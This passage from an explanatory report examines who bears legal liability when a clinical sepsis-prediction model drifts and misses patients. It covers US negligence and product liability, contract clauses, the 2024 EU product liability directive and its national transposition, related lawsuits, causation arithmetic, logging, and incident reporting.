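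The division of responsibility between developer and hospital depends on how much access the hospital has to the model. A developer that keeps its model closed and forbids changes keeps most of the control, so it should have most of the duty to repair. It should also give hospitals results by patient group, because they cannot inspect the model themselves.

A developer that publishes its model for free may not know who uses it and cannot recall the copies. A hospital that downloads the model can refit it and takes on most of the work of keeping it safe. The developer still answers for what it knew when it published. If tests had shown that the model missed sepsis in older patients and the documentation left this out, giving the model away does not excuse the omission. A small clinic may also lack the skills to refit the model, even though it is allowed to.

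### Negligence and product liability in the United States

To win a *negligence* claim, the daughter must show that someone owed her father a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused his death. The doctor is judged against what a competent doctor would have done, and a low score does not excuse ignoring confusion in a frail patient. Hospitals are usually liable for their employees' negligence and, in many states, for their own failures, such as poor maintenance of equipment. Failing to monitor a model could be one of those failures.

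AJMC (2026), a managed-care journal, reports that physicians are often held responsible in malpractice cases involving AI, although liability can extend to hospitals. Jurors' verdicts may depend on whether the AI found the problem. Bernstein and colleagues (2025) gave mock jurors a hypothetical case in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed. About 73% sided with the patient if an AI tool had detected the bleed, 56% if there was no AI, and 50% if the AI had missed it too. In this case, jurors may have been slightly more lenient toward the radiologist when the AI also missed the bleed than when there was no AI.

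Switching a model off can also carry legal risk. In a policy brief, Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2024) notes that older decision-support software has helped prevent injuries and malpractice claims, so refusing new tools could eventually count as a harmful choice. A hospital that suspends a drifting model should therefore record why it did so and which checks replace the model.

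The daughter could sue the developer under *product liability*, claiming that the design was defective or that the company failed to warn of a known weakness. In many states the failure-to-warn claim is close to negligence, because it depends on what the company knew or should have known. The earlier report from another customer would be her best evidence.

The developer has several defences. Some courts have treated software as a service, to which strict product liability does not apply. Under the *learned intermediary* rule, the maker of a medical product generally has to warn the doctor or hospital, not the patient. Federal approval can also block claims under state law. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that it blocks them for devices that passed the FDA's most demanding review. But a 1996 ruling left most claims open for devices cleared as similar to an existing product, and most AI devices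 are cleared this way.

She is unlikely to get compensation from the regulator, because US law largely protects federal agencies from lawsuits over policy judgements such as which products to investigate.

### Contracts that shift the cost to hospitals

The hospital's contract with the developer can determine who finally pays. Koppel and Kreda warned in 2009 that makers of health record software commonly used "hold harmless" clauses, which protected them even when their own product was at fault. The makers reasoned that clinicians should notice software errors, but the doctor in the invented case could not.

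Three kinds of contract clause matter most. A *disclaimer* says the developer does not promise that the model will be accurate. A *liability cap* limits what the developer owes, often to about a year's fees. An *indemnity* requires one side to cover the other's losses from a patient's claim. Suppose the hospital pays the daughter $1 million, the developer's silence was the main cause of the harm, and the contract caps the developer's liability at $200,000. The hospital bears at least $800,000, and may bear the full $1 million if it also agreed to indemnify the developer.

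Such clauses do not normally bind the patient, who never signed them. But they weaken the developer's reason to look for drift, since others bear most of the financial cost of missing it. A hospital with bargaining power can ask for an exception to the cap for faults the developer knew about and did not disclose. It can also ask for an indemnity that makes each party cover the losses it is at fault for, a promise of updates, and access to the records it would need to defend itself. Small hospitals often have to accept the standard terms.

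### The new European rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they were not careless. It counts software as a product, and its preamble, reproduced by the legal site Lexaris, includes cloud software and treats AI providers as manufacturers. It applies whether or not the software is a medical device, so it can cover the wellness apps and school safety tools that device law does not cover. The harm must be of a listed kind, such as death, injury or medically recognised damage to mental health, and the list does not include unequal treatment alone.

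Suppose the hospital is in Germany and the developer first sold the model in 2027. The daughter's claim would go through several steps:

1. *Was the model defective?* A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. For a product meant to prevent harm, courts must consider whether it failed to do so. No sepsis alert catches every case, so one missed patient is weak evidence. A fall from 80% to 60% in a foreseeable group of patients is much stronger.
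2. *Did the defect exist at the time of sale?* Manufacturers can normally escape liability if it probably did not. That defence is not available if the defect comes from software, an update or the lack of an update needed to maintain safety, as long as these were within the manufacturer's control. A developer that is able to supply updates has that control.
3. *Can she get the evidence?* If her claim is plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant records. If it refuses, the court presumes that the model was defective.
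4. *Does the hospital's mistake reduce what the developer owes her?* It does not, and neither does the contract between them. The developer can try to recover part of the money from the hospital afterwards under national law.

The second step matters most for drift. Under the previous law, from 1985, a developer could argue that the model was sound when it left the company and that the patients changed later. Under the new rule, a developer that could have updated the model can no longer argue this. It is less clear whether a change at one hospital makes an update "necessary to maintain safety", or whether a warning to that hospital would be enough. The developer can also argue that the state of scientific knowledge made the defect impossible to discover. That argument will be hard to sustain for an ordinary change in patients, because so many studies of drift have been published.

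Under the directive, releasing a better product or update is not sufficient proof that the earlier version was defective. A similar rule in US federal courts generally bars the use of later repairs as evidence of negligence or defect. Developers therefore need not leave a faulty model in place for fear that fixing it would amount to admitting liability.

A hospital that only uses a model is not its manufacturer, so a claim against it would fall under ordinary national law. The hospital becomes a manufacturer if it substantially modifies the model outside the developer's control, for example by refitting it without permission, and puts the result into use. A hospital that builds a model for itself also counts as a manufacturer, but it can be liable in that role only if it first used the model as part of a commercial activity. Courts will have to decide how that condition applies to public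 hospitals.

The directive exempts free and open-source software if its development and supply are not commercial. A university that publishes a sepsis model without charge would probably be exempt. A company that gives away a model to attract paying customers might not be, because the directive treats free supply in the course of business as commercial. A developer that builds a free component into a product it sells is liable for the whole product.

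### When and where the European rules apply

The directive covers products that reach the EU market or enter use from 9 December 2026, a start date that a correction in May 2026 moved one day earlier. Older products stay under the 1985 law, so a patient harmed in 2028 by a model first sold in 2024 may not benefit from the directive. A major new version might count as a new product, but a small recalibration probably would not.

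Each member state has to write the rules into its own law, and many were late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), an alert by a law firm that defends companies in such cases, counted the position less than four months before the deadline:

| Progress | Countries |
|---|---|
| Adopted | Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law prepared | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
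| First steps taken | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Germany has since joined the first group. *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Hausding, 2026) gives 8 October as the date of the parliamentary vote, and *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that parliament passed the law, which applies from 9 December. Austria had consulted on a draft until 12 November, but its parliament still had no government bill on 4 December, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). If a country misses the deadline, a patient there generally cannot use the directive directly against a private company and has to rely on existing national law.

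National laws will also differ. Reed Smith notes that Germany allows the defence that science could not have revealed the defect, while Finland does not. Finland and Sweden also propose making it easier to presume a defect or its causal link to the harm. CMS's *Transposition Time* notes that Northern Ireland must adopt the directive too. The rest of the United Kingdom keeps its 1987 law, which follows the old European rules.

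The Commission proposed a separate law to make fault-based claims over AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025. That law could have helped a patient suing a hospital, because the product rules mostly don't cover hospitals. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that members of the European Parliament were split in October 2026 over bringing such rules back.

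### Lawsuits so far

Court rulings on health software are rare. Mello and Guha (2024) searched US decisions on physical injuries involving software of any kind and found 51. Many other disputes probably ended in private settlements. The cases below concern related questions, but none is about drift.

| Case | Claim | Main steps |
|---|---|---|
| *Lowe v. Cerner* | The design of an ordering screen delayed oxygen monitoring after surgery, and the patient suffered brain damage | A trial judge ruled for the software company, and an appeals court revived the case in 2022 |
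| *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, filed 2023 | An insurer relied on nH Predict, which estimates how long patients need care after leaving hospital, to stop paying too early | In February 2025 a judge dismissed most claims but allowed those based on the insurance contract |
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, filed 2024 | A chatbot's design contributed to a 14-year-old's suicide | In May 2025 a judge allowed product liability claims, and in January 2026 the parties agreed to settle |
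| *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed 2025 | ChatGPT encouraged a 16-year-old's suicide | OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025 |

The UnitedHealth case is the closest to this subject because it concerns an organisation's use of a prediction model on people. The surviving claims do not depend on the model's accuracy. The plaintiffs argue that their policies promised decisions by medical staff, and that the company used a model to make them instead. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. A deployer can therefore face a claim over how it used a model even if the model worked as designed.

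The complaint against OpenAI alleges that the company's software flagged 377 of the boy's messages for self-harm content and that nobody intervened. If that is true, better detection would not have helped unless someone acted on it. The Character Technologies ruling matters for developers because the judge was willing to treat parts of the app's design as a product, but one trial judge's decision does not bind other courts.

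### Why harm from drift is hard to prove

In the invented case, the model misses 40 of 100 older patients with sepsis each year. A repaired version would still miss 20. If nothing else is known about the man, there is only a 50% chance that the repaired version would have flagged him.

An alert might not have saved him either. Suppose 40% of patients like him die when treatment is late and 30% when it is prompt. Of every four who die after late treatment, three would have died even with prompt treatment. The chance that drift caused his death is therefore 50% × 25%, or 12.5%, but a civil court normally requires more than 50%.

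On the same figures, drift causes about two extra deaths a year, because 20 more patients are missed and being missed raises each one's risk of death by 10 percentage points. Sixteen of the 40 missed patients die, but nobody can identify which two died because of the drift, so all 16 families could lose in court even though the harm to the group is certain.

Better records could double the figure to 25%, because the first uncertainty disappears if the hospital stored the man's data and the developer's repaired version flags him. Some US states also allow a claim for a *lost chance*. The man's chance of survival fell from 70% to 60%, so his family might receive a tenth of full compensation there. Other states reject or restrict such claims, and English courts generally do not allow them for personal injury.

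Under the European directive, once a claimant has proved a defect, the court presumes that it caused the harm if the harm is of a kind typical of that defect. Death after a missed sepsis alert may well qualify. The developer can then try to rebut the presumption with the calculation above, so the result may depend on how the court treats group statistics when it judges one death.

The records often do not exist. Noori and colleagues point out that medicine has no standard log of how, when and for whom staff use AI models. They propose one with nine fields, including the model version, the inputs, the output, the user and the outcome. Their software creates an entry even if the model fails to produce a result, so a missing alert still leaves a record. In a New York pilot with 2.9 million entries, they found that a model predicting whether patients would attend appointments performed worse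 in severe weather.

Logs also have to be kept long enough to cover later claims. The EU's AI Act will require deployers to keep them for at least six months, but a patient has three years to sue after learning of the harm, the defect and who is liable. The right to claim usually ends ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if an injury was slow to appear. A hospital that deletes its logs after six months may destroy evidence that would have cleared it, not only evidence against it.

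There is also little to compare a failing model with. Lunde (2026) reviewed 1,357 AI devices authorised by the FDA by December 2025 and found only three with studies of outcomes that matter to patients, such as death or readmission. Without a measure of how many lives a model saves when it works, a family will struggle to show how many deaths resulted from its failure.

### What incident reports capture and miss

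Incident reports pooled from several hospitals could reveal problems that the hospitals cannot see on their own. But as the previous section explained, someone must suspect that the device contributed to harm before a report is made, and in the invented case nothing would have raised that suspicion.

Reports to the FDA often do not show whether AI was involved in the problem. Handley and colleagues (2024) read 429 reports about AI devices. About 25% described a problem that might have involved the AI, and 35% had too little information to tell. The reports also do not state how many patients a device was used on, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from them. Software that is not legally a device can stay outside the reporting system.

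ECRI runs a voluntary reporting network that fills some of these gaps. It accepts reports about any AI tool used in patient care, including wrong outputs that staff caught before they reached a patient. Its experts investigate each report, tell the sender what they found, and warn manufacturers, hospitals and regulators of serious hazards. The service is free and confidential, which may encourage people to report their own organisation's problems.

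But staff still have to recognise an error. When ECRI surveyed 124 people, most of them in charge of quality, safety, risk or compliance, 31% had seen an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure whether they had. Eleven people (about 9%) reported an error that had reached a patient or affected a decision. The survey was small and cannot be used to estimate rates in hospitals generally. The ECRI (2026) list of top patient safety concerns also includes poor recognition and reporting of harm, and a culture of blame that hinders learning.

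US law keeps confidential much of what hospitals send to federally listed patient safety organisations, so that fear of lawsuits does not stop them from reporting. A family may therefore be unable to obtain the analysis that would explain a death, although they can still get the original medical records.

Reporting systems could detect more drift if hospitals reported patterns as well as single events. A report on the man's death would describe one missed case of sepsis, and any model can miss a case. If the hospital also reported that the model had caught sepsis in 30 of 50 older patients instead of 40, and gave the version number and the date the nearby hospital closed, the developer and the other 19 hospitals could compare this with their own records.
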